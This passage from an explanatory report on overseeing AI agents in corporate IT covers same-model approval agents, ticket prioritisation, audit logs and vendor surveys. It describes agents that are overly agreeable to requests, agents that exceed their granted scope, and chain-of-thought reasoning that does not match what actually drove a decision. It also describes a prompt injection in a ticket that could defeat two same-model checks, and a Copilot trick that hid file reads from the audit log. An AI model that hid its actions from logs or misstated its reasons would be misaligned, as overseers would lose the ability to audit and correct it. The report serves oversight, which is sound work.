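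The IT manager is also more likely to hear about wrong refusals than wrong grants. An employee who is wrongly refused access cannot work and will soon complain, while one who is given access to an extra folder has no reason to complain and may not have noticed. If the manager adjusts the agent's instructions in response to complaints, she will tend to make it more lenient, and wrong grants will increase while complaints fall.

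### One model on both sides of an approval

Separation of duties makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It also gives a second person the chance to notice an honest mistake. A company loses both benefits if one agent both prepares and approves an access grant, and it can lose most of both benefits even with two agents.

Managers are slow and agents produce a great many requests, so a company has an obvious reason to have a second agent handle approvals. Paul Fipps, an executive at the software company ServiceNow, said some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check (Burleigh, 2026, *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*). ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so the clients he describes are also a market for its products.

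Suppose Aldermoor installs a second agent, using the same model as the first, to approve access to payroll. The agents have different names and logins, so they formally satisfy a rule that the approver must differ from the preparer. But they read the same ticket and access policy, so an ambiguous sentence in the policy that misleads the first may well mislead the second. An attacker could also get past both agents without an accomplice by hiding an instruction in the ticket, provided the same text works on both.

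The benefit of a second check depends on how often the two agents make the same mistake. If the second agent catches nine out of ten wrong grants, Aldermoor's 3.6 a week fall to 0.36, or about 19 a year. If it repeats the first agent's mistake in eight cases out of ten, 2.9 a week get through, or about 150 a year. These catch rates are also invented. Aldermoor could not learn its own rate by counting the second agent's refusals, because some of them would be mistakes too.

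Yu and colleagues observe that separate responsibilities form an enforceable security boundary only when the components also have separate credentials and privileges and do not fail together. Giving two agents their own logins may meet the requirement for separate credentials, but it is harder to keep them from failing together if they are copies of one model, because they had the same training.

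#### The shopkeeper and its manager

An experiment at Anthropic is a rare public example of one agent supervising another built on the same model. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, kept notes between conversations and decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

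Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. After one pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were almost all of its customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

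All of these decisions were within Claudius's permissions. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. The same tendency would be a serious weakness in an agent that grants access, because most of its conversations begin with a request.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools, including one that showed what each item had cost. It also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the leniency continued in other forms.

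Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another episode, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the manager. After some confusion, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to reverse this.

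The Mihir episode is relevant to approval by chat message. Kortix's instructions tell the agent to ignore an approval from anyone who is not on the list, including the person who made the request. That rule is right, but it is only an instruction to the model, so it is safer for the access system to check the approver's identity.

The shop did better in the second phase, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It also thought that a separate agent for custom clothing helped, because the two agents had clearly different jobs. It was less sure that Cash, the manager, had helped, and suggested that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

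This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months and had no comparable shop without a manager. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The experiment used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to talk into a bad deal. Still, it shows that a manager agent can refuse many requests, and look strict, while letting through most of what the company deployed it to stop.

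### Decisions without a refusal

An employee who is refused payroll access knows about the decision and can ask for the reason, complain to her manager or apply again. If an agent ranks her support ticket last, she receives no refusal and just waits. She cannot tell whether the service desk is busy, her problem is minor, or the agent misread her message.

Ranking requests can have the same effect as refusing them. If an engineer at Aldermoor needs a folder for a two o'clock meeting and the service desk reaches her ticket at three, she has to attend the meeting without it. A company's appeal procedure will not help her, because such procedures usually start when an employee receives a decision, and she received none.

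Routing errors can cause a similar delay. If the agent sends a network fault to the team that handles laptops, the ticket waits until someone there reads it and forwards it, then joins a second queue. Routing also determines which employees get the work, and EU law regulates some forms of automated task allocation.

Even the employees who handle the tickets may not notice when an agent ranks one too low. They start at the top of the list, where the tickets look urgent and sensibly ordered, and open the misranked one only after it has been delayed.

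### What a wrong label costs

A simple queueing model shows how much a label matters. Suppose tickets reach a service desk at random, averaging nine an hour, three of them urgent. The desk can handle ten an hour, so a ticket takes six minutes on average, but the time varies randomly and some take much longer. Staff finish their current ticket before starting another. They then take the oldest urgent ticket, or the oldest of the others if no urgent one is waiting.

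Let λ be the number of tickets that arrive in an hour and μ the number the desk can handle. The desk's load is ρ = λ/μ, which here is 0.9. The load from urgent tickets alone, ρᵤ, is 0.3. W₀ is the average time a new ticket must wait for staff to finish the one they are working on.

```
W₀                        = λ / μ²                    = 0.09 hours  = 5.4 minutes
Wait in order of arrival  = W₀ / (1 − ρ)              = 0.9 hours   = 54 minutes
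Wait if urgent            = W₀ / (1 − ρᵤ)             = 0.129 hours = 7.7 minutes
Wait if not urgent        = W₀ / ((1 − ρᵤ) × (1 − ρ)) = 1.29 hours  = 77 minutes
```

W₀ is 5.4 minutes because the desk is busy 90% of the time, and when it is busy, the current ticket needs another six minutes on average. An urgent ticket also waits for the urgent tickets ahead of it. Any other ticket waits for everything ahead of it and for the urgent tickets that arrive while it waits, which is why its wait is so long.

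If the agent labels an urgent ticket as ordinary, that ticket waits 77 minutes on average instead of 7.7. The tenfold difference comes from the last factor in the formula, 1/(1 − ρ), so it depends on how busy the desk is. At a load of 80%, an ordinary ticket waits five times as long as an urgent one, and at 95%, twenty times as long. If a company cuts its service-desk staff because an agent now sorts the tickets, the load on the remaining staff rises and each sorting mistake causes a longer delay.

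The model treats the desk as a single worker. If five staff members each handle two tickets an hour, all the waits are about 15% shorter, but the tenfold ratio remains. At a real desk, staff also sometimes interrupt their work for an emergency, and an employee who has waited an hour may call.

Systematic mistakes are hard to see in the usual statistics. The table shows the average wait in minutes under different kinds of labelling.

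| Labelling | Tickets labelled urgent | Other tickets | All tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priorities | – | – | 54 |
| All labels correct | 7.7 | 77 | 54 |
| One urgent ticket in ten labelled ordinary | 7.4 | 74 | 54 |
| Half of ordinary tickets labelled urgent | 13.5 | 135 | 54 |

In the third row, 12 urgent tickets in a 40-hour week wait 74 minutes each. The average wait for tickets labelled urgent still improves slightly, because fewer tickets have that label, and the overall average stays the same. A manager who watches only these averages would conclude that the agent was doing a little better. In the last row, the agent agrees too readily that tickets are urgent, so everyone who persuades it gets help sooner at the expense of people who described their problems modestly.

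### ServiceNow's 90%

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage service-desk tickets, announced in February 2026 that its agents were "handling 90%+ of employee IT requests" within its own company. It also introduced an agent for Level 1, the first and simplest level of IT support. This agent resets passwords, fixes network problems and grants access to software, and it passes a case to a person when it needs help.

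ServiceNow's announcement used the word "handling" for the 90% figure, though people often repeat the claim as "90% of tickets resolved". ServiceNow said the new agent was resolving the cases assigned to it, but didn't say what percentage it resolved. The total behind the 90% is also uncertain, because ServiceNow referred to employee IT requests, while The Daily Perspective's *The IT Help Desk Bot That Won't Make Stuff Up* (2026) applied the figure to Level 1 tickets. An agent could handle 90% of these simplest tickets but a much smaller share of all IT problems.

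Even "resolved" can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, an agent closes 90 of 100 IT support tickets without human help, but 12 of those 90 employees still have their problem. Five open a new ticket, and the other seven ask a colleague or give up. The company could report that the agent resolved 90% of tickets because it closed them, or 85% because five people came back, although the agent fixed the problem for only 78 employees.

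In an account of its own service desk, ServiceNow reports that "resolution efficiency" rose from 81% to 96%, but it does not define the term. It also says it has moved 85% of its IT support agents to other work. If that is accurate, it is better evidence than the 90% figure, because a company could hardly move so many people while most tickets still needed them. CX Today's *ServiceNow Launches AI That Resolves Tickets 99% Faster Than Human Agents* attributes the figures to ServiceNow's use of its own product. ServiceNow does not name anyone outside the company who checked them.

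The claim in that headline is also unclear because ServiceNow did not say whether the time included waiting, though it did fairly compare the agent with people handling the same cases. At the service desk in the queueing example, an average ticket waits 54 minutes and takes six minutes of work when staff take tickets in order of arrival. An agent that started at once and also needed six minutes would be 90% faster without working any faster than a person. To be 99% faster, it would have to finish in 36 seconds, which is plausible for a password reset.

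In ServiceNow's February announcement, the chief information officer of Raleigh, North Carolina, said that one of the company's AI products was "resolving 98% of initial touchpoints" by routing requests to the right destination. That figure counts a request as resolved when it is sent to the correct team. In October, ServiceNow's *Raleigh, North Carolina, reduces IT service desk costs by 66%* reported that the city's agents resolved nearly half of IT support requests autonomously, with a target of 85%. The two figures cover different products, so they do not show a decline, but the October figure is a better guide to how often an agent finishes the job.

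Other companies' figures have similar problems. IBM's *AskIT* reports that IBM's support assistant resolves 86% of "issues" without a person, but elsewhere gives the same figure for "routine issues". IBM's count of calls and chats to its support staff is more useful because it measures how often employees still needed a person. IBM says these fell from over a million a year in 2021 to fewer than 100,000 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to help articles it rewrote in the same period. Microsoft aims to reduce support tickets by at least 40% with its internal help agent. Docusign's 90% for IT tickets, which Fortune (2026) reported in May, is also a target.

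### How accurately agents sort tickets

In Raleigh's announcement, ServiceNow also says that 98% of the city's tickets reached the right team on first contact, but it does not explain who judged which team was right. If tickets were counted as correctly routed whenever nobody reassigned them, the figure would include misrouted tickets that the receiving team handled anyway. None of these companies cites an independent measurement of how accurately its agent routes or prioritizes tickets.

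Aldermoor could make this measurement without much difficulty by taking a random sample of tickets, having two experienced service-desk employees label each one without seeing the agent's label, and comparing the results. The employees would sometimes disagree with each other, and how often they did would show how much accuracy to expect from the agent. The sample would have to include tickets from the bottom of the queue, and the employees would have to judge each ticket by its original message, because a fault that looked minor in the morning may have stopped a factory by the afternoon.

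The result should also separate ordinary tickets labelled urgent from urgent tickets labelled ordinary, because the second error causes much longer delays. The desk in the queueing example receives nine tickets an hour, or 360 in a 40-hour week, and 120 of those are urgent. An agent that set priorities with 98% accuracy would mislabel about seven tickets a week. If all seven were ordinary tickets labelled urgent, the truly urgent tickets would wait a few seconds longer, but if all seven were urgent tickets labelled ordinary, about one urgent ticket in 17 would wait more than an hour.

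## What an agent's audit trail records and what it misses

Suppose that in November a security employee at Aldermoor notices that a designer in marketing can open the folder for the unannounced product. The agent gave the designer access on 15 June, when she asked for the campaign folder. Nobody remembers the request, so the security employee has to work from the audit trail, the record of who did what, when and under whose authority. Whether he or she can find the explanation depends on auditability, the ability of someone outside the process to establish from records what happened. A company can store millions of log entries and still have little auditability if the entries omit an important fact or nobody can tell which ones belong together.

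### What an auditor needs to know

An auditor asks five questions about a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what they did, what information they used, and why. A company can answer the first four from ordinary records if it keeps the right data. The fifth requires separate methods, because a model's stated reasoning may not match what caused its action.

| Question | Data needed | How the data gets lost |
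|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | An identifier for the agent, the running copy and the run | The agent uses an employee's login, or several agents share a service account |
| On whose authority? | The delegation chain: everyone who passed on permission, the limits they set, and any approval | The token names only the user, or nobody records changes to the agent's settings |
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call with its details and its result | The log contains the request without the outcome, or only the agent's own description |
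| On what information? | The documents, memory notes and instructions the model received, and the model's version | Someone edits a document later, or the log keeps titles without contents |

An agent's name is rarely enough to identify it. An agent instance is one running copy, with its own task and memory. Two instances of the same product may hold different notes and so treat the same request differently, but a log that lists only "IT agent" doesn't show which instance acted.

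When an agent has standing authority, no one approves each decision individually, so it is hard to reconstruct later what authorized a particular one. At Aldermoor, the authority for the designer's access comes from limits the IT manager set when she installed the agent. If she changed those limits in August and kept no dated copy of the old ones, the security employee would judge a June decision by the August limits.

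To find out what the agent did, an auditor should start with the system that carried out the action. Aldermoor's agent wrote in the ticket that it had added the designer to the campaign folder. A language model produced that sentence, and it is wrong. The company directory, which stores group memberships, separately recorded the number of the group she actually joined. But that entry may not include the ticket number, in which case the security employee has to match the two records by time.

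The information behind a decision disappears fastest. An agent may have read an access policy that the IT department later revised, or marketing notes that the agent itself later overwrote. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent researcher's proposed design for governing AI in companies, lists the minimum evidence to keep each time an agent retrieves a document: the search query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision on whether they may see the source, the source's identifier and version, and a reason code for allowing, refusing or redacting it. The version is easy to overlook because the log seems complete without it until someone edits the document.

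### A real log, field by field

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, and customers use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Both write to Microsoft's general audit log. The record below is invented, but its field names come from Microsoft's manual as of February 2026. In this example, Aldermoor built its agent in Copilot Studio, and the designer made her request in a Teams chat.

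| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, RecordType, Workload | CopilotInteraction (the first two), Copilot | The kind of event and the kind of AI application |
| AppIdentity | Copilot.Studio, then a number | The application |
| AppHost, Contexts | Teams; a chat and its number | The program and the place in it where the user was working |
| AgentId, AgentName, AgentVersion | A number; AccessHelper; 25.001 | The agent and its version |
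| AccessedResources | Access policy.docx, read, success | Each file, email or other resource the agent accessed, what it did there and whether that worked |
| SensitivityLabelId | A number standing for "internal" | How confidential the resource is |
| PolicyDetails | Empty | The rule that blocked or restricted access, if one did |
| XPIADetected | False | Whether the software detected a prompt injection in the resource |
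| AISystemPlugin | Empty | Extensions in use, including web search |
| Messages | Two numbers, one marked as a prompt | The user's request and the agent's reply |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | A name, version and provider | The model |

Each item in AccessedResources has fields for sensitivity, policy and prompt injection. Every record also identifies the user and the time. Two other fields give the user's region and, for Microsoft's data-analysis product Fabric, the computing capacity involved.

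This log identifies the actor well but records much less about who or what authorized the action. It separates the agent from the user, which would not be possible if the agent used the user's login. It also gives the agent's version, though none of the listed fields distinguishes two running copies of the same version. PolicyDetails explains why an action was refused, but no listed field gives the rule that allowed an action, the person who approved it, or the person who gave the agent its permissions.

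The log's list of resources is its best evidence of what information the agent had. But each entry identifies the file, not the version the agent read, so the security employee has to rely on the file store having kept June's access policy. The manual also lists no field for the memory notes in the model's input, so the log would not show if the agent confused the two folders because of a note it had stored in March.

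The audit record also omits the text of the conversation, since its Messages field holds only identifying numbers. The text is in a separate compliance record in the user's mailbox, where Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found it in encoded form. This separation protects the conversations. Without it, according to *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, administrators could read their colleagues' conversations, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect them all. However, an investigator needs access to both stores, and both records must still exist when she looks.

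Microsoft designed this schema around conversations, in which a user writes a prompt and Copilot replies. A persistent agent may start work because of a timer or a new ticket, so a company has to find out which log, if any, covers those runs. Microsoft logs employees' use of other vendors' agents only if an administrator turns on a paid service, and it keeps those records for 180 days, even if the law requires longer. A record from 15 June would disappear on 12 December, a few weeks after Aldermoor's security employee noticed the problem.

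### The files Copilot left out

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on Microsoft's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log recording it. He then found that he could cause this by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file in its summary. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, says this worked with any file.

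The defect hid the reading of files, but it gave nobody access to new ones, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competitor. The log would show that the employee had used Copilot, but the list of resources would be empty, as it is for a question that needs no files. Korman first came across the defect by accident, so some customers' logs were probably incomplete even though nobody had tried to hide anything.

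Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once, and Copilot's behaviour began to change within a week. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and he could publish on 18 August. It rated the flaw "important", one grade below "critical", but declined to assign it a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, saying the fix would reach customers automatically. On 14 August, it told him that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman is the source for these statements by Microsoft, and he strongly disagreed with them, but the heise online article *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft informed neither those affected nor the public. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

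The fix seems to work. When Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document about the defect without linking to it, the audit record listed the files Copilot had read. But the fix does not restore missing entries, so customers with gaps in their logs need to know about them. Otherwise they may later treat an empty field as evidence that nobody opened a file. Microsoft's argument that customers had nothing to do makes sense only for flaws that let attackers in, where closing the flaw ends the danger.

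Microsoft had a second logging problem at about the same time, this one with changes to agents' settings, including who could use them. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports research at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Knowles created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with the list in Microsoft's manual of events that should be logged. Four kinds of change were missing. An employee with editing rights could remove an agent's login requirement, switch off the recording of its conversations, share it with other users and publish the new version without any of these steps appearing in the log. An outsider could then question the agent anonymously, and the log would miss those questions too, because it records conversations only with signed-in users.

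Microsoft also rated this problem "important" and fixed the logging of all four events by October 2025. In November, Datadog found that changes to login requirements and to conversation recording were again missing from the logs in some tests. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the fault. A log that records an event only sometimes is harder to deal with than one that never records it, because a single successful test can wrongly suggest that the logging works.

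### Losses across hand-offs

Even when every system keeps a good log, an auditor has to connect the entries. Suppose the designer's request starts in a chat and passes to the ticket system, then to the IT agent, and then to a second agent that makes directory changes. The second agent obtains a token from the authorisation server and changes a group in the directory, and the file server later reads the new membership. An auditor can trace each of these six hand-offs if the receiving system stores something that identifies the previous entry, such as a ticket number.

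If each hand-off keeps its link with probability p, independently of the others, a request can be traced through all n hand-offs with probability pⁿ.

```
p = 0.95,  n = 6     0.95⁶  = 0.735    about 74% of requests
p = 0.99,  n = 6     0.99⁶  = 0.941    about 94%
p = 0.95,  n = 10    0.95¹⁰ = 0.599    about 60%
```

If each hand-off keeps 95% of its links, an investigator could not fully trace about 80 of the 300 requests that Aldermoor's agent decides alone each week. To trace 95% of requests over six hand-offs, Aldermoor would need to keep about 99.1% of the links at each one.

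Real losses are unlikely to be independent. If the same 5% of requests lost their links at every hand-off, 95% of requests would remain traceable, but only 70% would if no request lost more than one link. If five hand-offs were perfect and the sixth lost 30% of its links, 70% of requests would again be traceable and the average link rate would still be 95%. This last pattern is the best of the three because Aldermoor could solve the whole problem by repairing one connection. The company should measure each hand-off separately.

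When a link is missing, an investigator can try to match entries by time. Aldermoor's agent makes only seven or eight of these decisions in a working hour, so there will often be a single plausible match. But if the ticket system fails overnight and the agent then clears the backlog in two minutes, there may be forty plausible matches.

Hand-offs between companies are harder because no single organisation holds all the logs, and different vendors' products may not preserve a token's list of earlier agents. Sure lists fragmented logs as a typical failure of company AI systems, with the model, the retrieved documents and the tool calls recorded in separate places.

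### What a hash chain proves

An auditor also has to know that nobody changed the entries later. A common safeguard is a hash chain, which depends on a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single letter produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that give the same string.

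Let eᵢ be the i-th entry in the log, H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. The log software stores a hash hᵢ with every entry:

```
h₀ = a fixed starting value
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)
```

Suppose Aldermoor's log has 1,000 entries and an administrator alters entry 400. Recalculating h₄₀₀ from the altered entry gives a different hash. Because h₄₀₁ is calculated from h₄₀₀, it changes too, and so does every later hash up to h₁₀₀₀. An auditor who wrote down h₁₀₀₀ before the change will see that the recalculated value doesn't match. Removing or inserting an entry in the middle has the same effect.

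An outside auditor needs a copy of the log's latest hash, because an administrator who controls the whole log could otherwise change entry 400, recalculate the 601 hashes from there to the end and leave a chain with no visible fault. Aldermoor could send the auditor this hash every night. Entries written since the last transfer would still be unprotected, and someone could delete the newest of them and leave a shorter chain that passes the check.

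A hash chain cannot show that the log is complete, because an entry that the software never writes is never hashed. Copilot's records that lacked file names would still have formed a valid chain, and an auditor could have proved that nobody had tampered with them.

A hash-chained log can't show that an entry is true. If someone in a chat persuades an agent that the payroll manager has agreed to a request, and the agent writes "approved by payroll manager" in the log, the chain preserves that sentence exactly. The agent's signature on the entry would show only that the agent made the claim. A digital signature from the manager's own login would help a little, because it would show that her login had approved something.

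Checking whether the log is complete requires a second source. Each week, Aldermoor could compare the number of group changes the directory records under the agent's account with the number in the agent's log. If the directory had 312 and the log had 300, someone would have to explain the missing twelve. The company could also carry out a known action and look for the entry, as Knowles did. It should repeat the test after software updates, because two of the events she had seen Microsoft repair went missing again within weeks.

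### What vendors disclose about logging

Customers cannot learn much about an agent's logs from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, 13 of them for business workflows. The researchers used public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the products. Ten agents showed users detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. For many of the business agents, the researchers could not establish whether a customer can monitor an individual run.

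Twelve of the 30 agents in the index offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. These agents may still have audit logs, because usage monitoring may cover only how much a customer uses the product, and a vendor may keep records that its public pages do not mention. Conversely, a trace shown on a user's screen may not be stored for an auditor. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index predates OpenAI's Frontier and Dots.

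The index has more information on what agents reveal to other companies' websites. Six of the 30 agents explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. If Maria's agent orders parts from a supplier, the visit may therefore look in the supplier's log as if Maria made it herself.

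Responsibility for the records can also be split between vendor and customer. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates, as a joint product in which neither side can fully control or see the other's contribution. HubSpot's software selects the model, while the customer fills in the instructions and decides which actions need approval. An auditor who wants the model's version, the instructions and the approval for one decision may have to ask both companies.

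### What companies believe and what they can do

Several surveys compare companies' confidence in their oversight of agents with their actual practice. Nearly all come from vendors that sell products for improving that oversight. The surveys also rely on what respondents say, and no surveyor inspected any logs.

The most detailed source is a survey by Delinea (2026), a company that sells software for controlling what people and machines can access. It covers 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. The table gives the leaders' answers, taken from Delinea's release and from Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*.

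| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation has a formal policy on which data AI may access | 99.7% |
| It checks AI access against the policy in real time | About 51% |
| It has no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends | 42% |
| It can always trace access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it | 36% |
| It detected the latest access beyond an agent's scope as it happened | Fewer than one in five |

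The word "always" makes the 36% hard to interpret, because a company that can trace 99 cases out of 100 would have to answer no, as would one that can trace none. Delinea also found that 55% of organisations took a day or longer to notice an agent's overreach. An agent that works through the night could repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. The 55% may be too favourable, because respondents can describe only the overreach that someone eventually noticed.

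Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports much more confident answers. Okta, also a vendor, commissioned the survey, which polled 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries in March. Of the executives, 95% were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope, but only 34% said their organisation always applied the same security controls to its digital workforce as to its employees.

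Okta's 95% and Delinea's one in five are compatible because Okta asked whether executives felt able to detect a problem, while Delinea asked whether respondents had done so the last time. The respondents also differed, since Okta's included chief executives, who seldom read logs. Confidence seems to be lower among people closer to the work. In *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a separate Okta survey of heads of security, only 46% agreed that they could control what their agents interact with, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly.

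The surveys also disagree about how often things go wrong, mostly because they count different things.

| Vendor survey | What it counted in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Confirmed or suspected security or privacy incidents involving agents | 88% |
| Delinea | AI access to sensitive data beyond its intended scope | 87% |
| Okta | Any AI-related security issue or close call | 58% |

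Delinea's figure includes leaders who only suspected overreach. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of those leaders had confirmed it, which lowers the share to about 65%. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that the security company Cequence also found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its scope. But more than half of those cases were near misses, and only 29% of all organisations reported measurable harm.

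Gravitee's figure on agent monitoring changed as other writers repeated it. Gravitee (2026) announced a vendor survey of 750 technology executives at large US and British firms, reporting that 47% of agents were neither actively monitored nor secured. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports almost the reverse, that 47.1% of agents were monitored or secured. SiliconANGLE's *Why every AI agent needs an org chart* (2026), by an executive at the software company AvePoint, follows the second version and describes more than half of agents as "without any security oversight or logging".

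Gravitee's own estimate of 1.5 million unmonitored agents out of 3 million fits either percentage equally well, because 47% would be 1.4 million and 53% would be 1.6 million. The AvePoint executive also calls all 3 million ungoverned. The accounts differ on the sample size too, which *Healthcare AI Agent Security Crisis* (2026) gives as 900 people. At most, these accounts support the conclusion that respondents believed that about half of their agents were unmonitored. They do not support the claim about logging, because a company can store a log that nobody monitors.

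Delinea's 99.7% for formal policies also looks odd beside other results. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 37% of security leaders reported a formal AI policy. A year before its latest survey, Delinea (2025) found that 57% of organisations had an acceptable-use policy for AI tools. Companies may have written many policies since then, but the questions also differ. An acceptable-use policy tells employees how they may use AI, while a rule about which data AI may open could be one paragraph in an older security policy. A figure so close to 100% suggests that almost any written rule counted as a formal policy.

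Only one of these surveys compares respondents' confidence with auditors' findings. In October, Delinea (2026) published a survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance-technology leaders in the United States and Britain. While 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an external audit, 26% said that auditors' findings about access had recurred in consecutive years, and 25% had findings that had stayed open for three years or more. Those findings cover employees' access as well as agents', and some may be minor. Even so, at least a fifth of the respondents must have been confident of withstanding an audit even though auditors had reported the same access problem in consecutive years.

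## Finding out why an agent acted

Even a complete audit trail may not show why an agent made a decision. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they act, in what is called a chain of thought, and the company can read it. It can also ask the agent for an explanation afterwards, or run the case again with one input changed and see whether the decision changes. These three methods can give three different answers about the same decision.

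### One refusal and three explanations

In this invented case, Priya repairs returned instruments at Aldermoor and asks for access to the shared folder of factory test results. The agent, which has standing authority over shared folders, refuses. Aldermoor saved the reasoning the agent wrote before refusing. The agent wrote that the access policy gives the folder to staff who need test results for their work, and that a repair technician does not need them.

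Priya complains, and a week later the IT manager asks the agent why it refused. The agent answers that Priya had not completed the course on handling company data. She hadn't, and the policy does require the course, but the course does not appear in the agent's reasoning from the day of the refusal.

The manager then reruns the case on a test copy of the agent. She gives the copy everything the original received that day and disconnects it from the company directory so that it cannot change anyone's access. A model can respond differently to the same input, so she runs each version 20 times.

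| What the manager changed | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Priya's job, from repair technician to test engineer | 17 |
| Her training record, from no course to course completed | 18 |
| A note from March in the agent's memory, now removed | 2 |

In the March note, the agent had recorded an instruction to hold all new requests for test results until an audit was over. The audit ended in April, but nobody removed the note. The agent refused even a test engineer when the note was in place, but nearly always gave a repair technician access without it. The manager can solve the problem by deleting the note. If she had trusted the agent's stated reasoning, she would have rewritten the policy, and if she had trusted its later explanation, she would have sent Priya on a course. Either way, the agent would probably have refused Priya again.

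The later explanation deserves the least trust. When the manager asks, the agent can't see its original reasoning unless the software stored it and supplies it again. Otherwise, the agent reads the ticket, the policy and Priya's record, and writes a reason that fits them. A different model with the same documents could do this equally well. The stated reasoning deserves more trust because it came before the refusal and may have influenced it.

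Rerun tests have limits too. With nothing changed, the agent still granted access in two runs out of 20. If the manager had run each version only once, an irrelevant change would have had about a one in ten chance of appearing to reverse the decision. Changing one input at a time can also miss causes. If Priya's job and the March note had each been enough for a refusal, changing either one alone would have made no difference, and the manager would have had to change both together. Reruns can show which input mattered, but not how the model used it.

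The test also requires an exact copy of the inputs and the same version of the model. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the manager is testing a different agent. She needed 80 runs to explain one refusal. At that rate, explaining all 15,600 decisions the agent makes alone each year would take about 1.25 million runs, so Aldermoor would have to limit reruns to disputed cases and a random sample.

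### How researchers test stated reasoning

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Because that process is hard to observe directly, they usually look for behaviour that is inconsistent with the stated reasoning, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains.

One common test is a rerun in which the researcher adds an input:

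1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again, this time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

```
                     answers changed by the hint, where the reasoning acknowledges it
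Faithfulness rate =  ----------------------------------------------------------------
                                  all answers changed by the hint
```

Priya's case would count as unfaithful, because the March note changed the decision and the stated reasoning left it out.

Other researchers edit the reasoning itself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. If an edit doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on the edited part.

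Another method is to ask the agent questions that contradict each other, which requires no planted hints or edits. An investigator at Aldermoor could ask the agent in separate runs whether the policy allows Priya to open the folder and whether it forbids her to. If the agent answered yes both times, with a reasonable-looking argument for each, the investigator could learn little from the arguments about why it had answered yes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others on tests of this kind, but not entirely faithful.

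All these tests can expose unfaithful reasoning more easily than they can confirm faithful reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank, whose argument the *Dissociation* paper also summarises, point out that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. A model that mentions every planted hint may still omit other influences on its answer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

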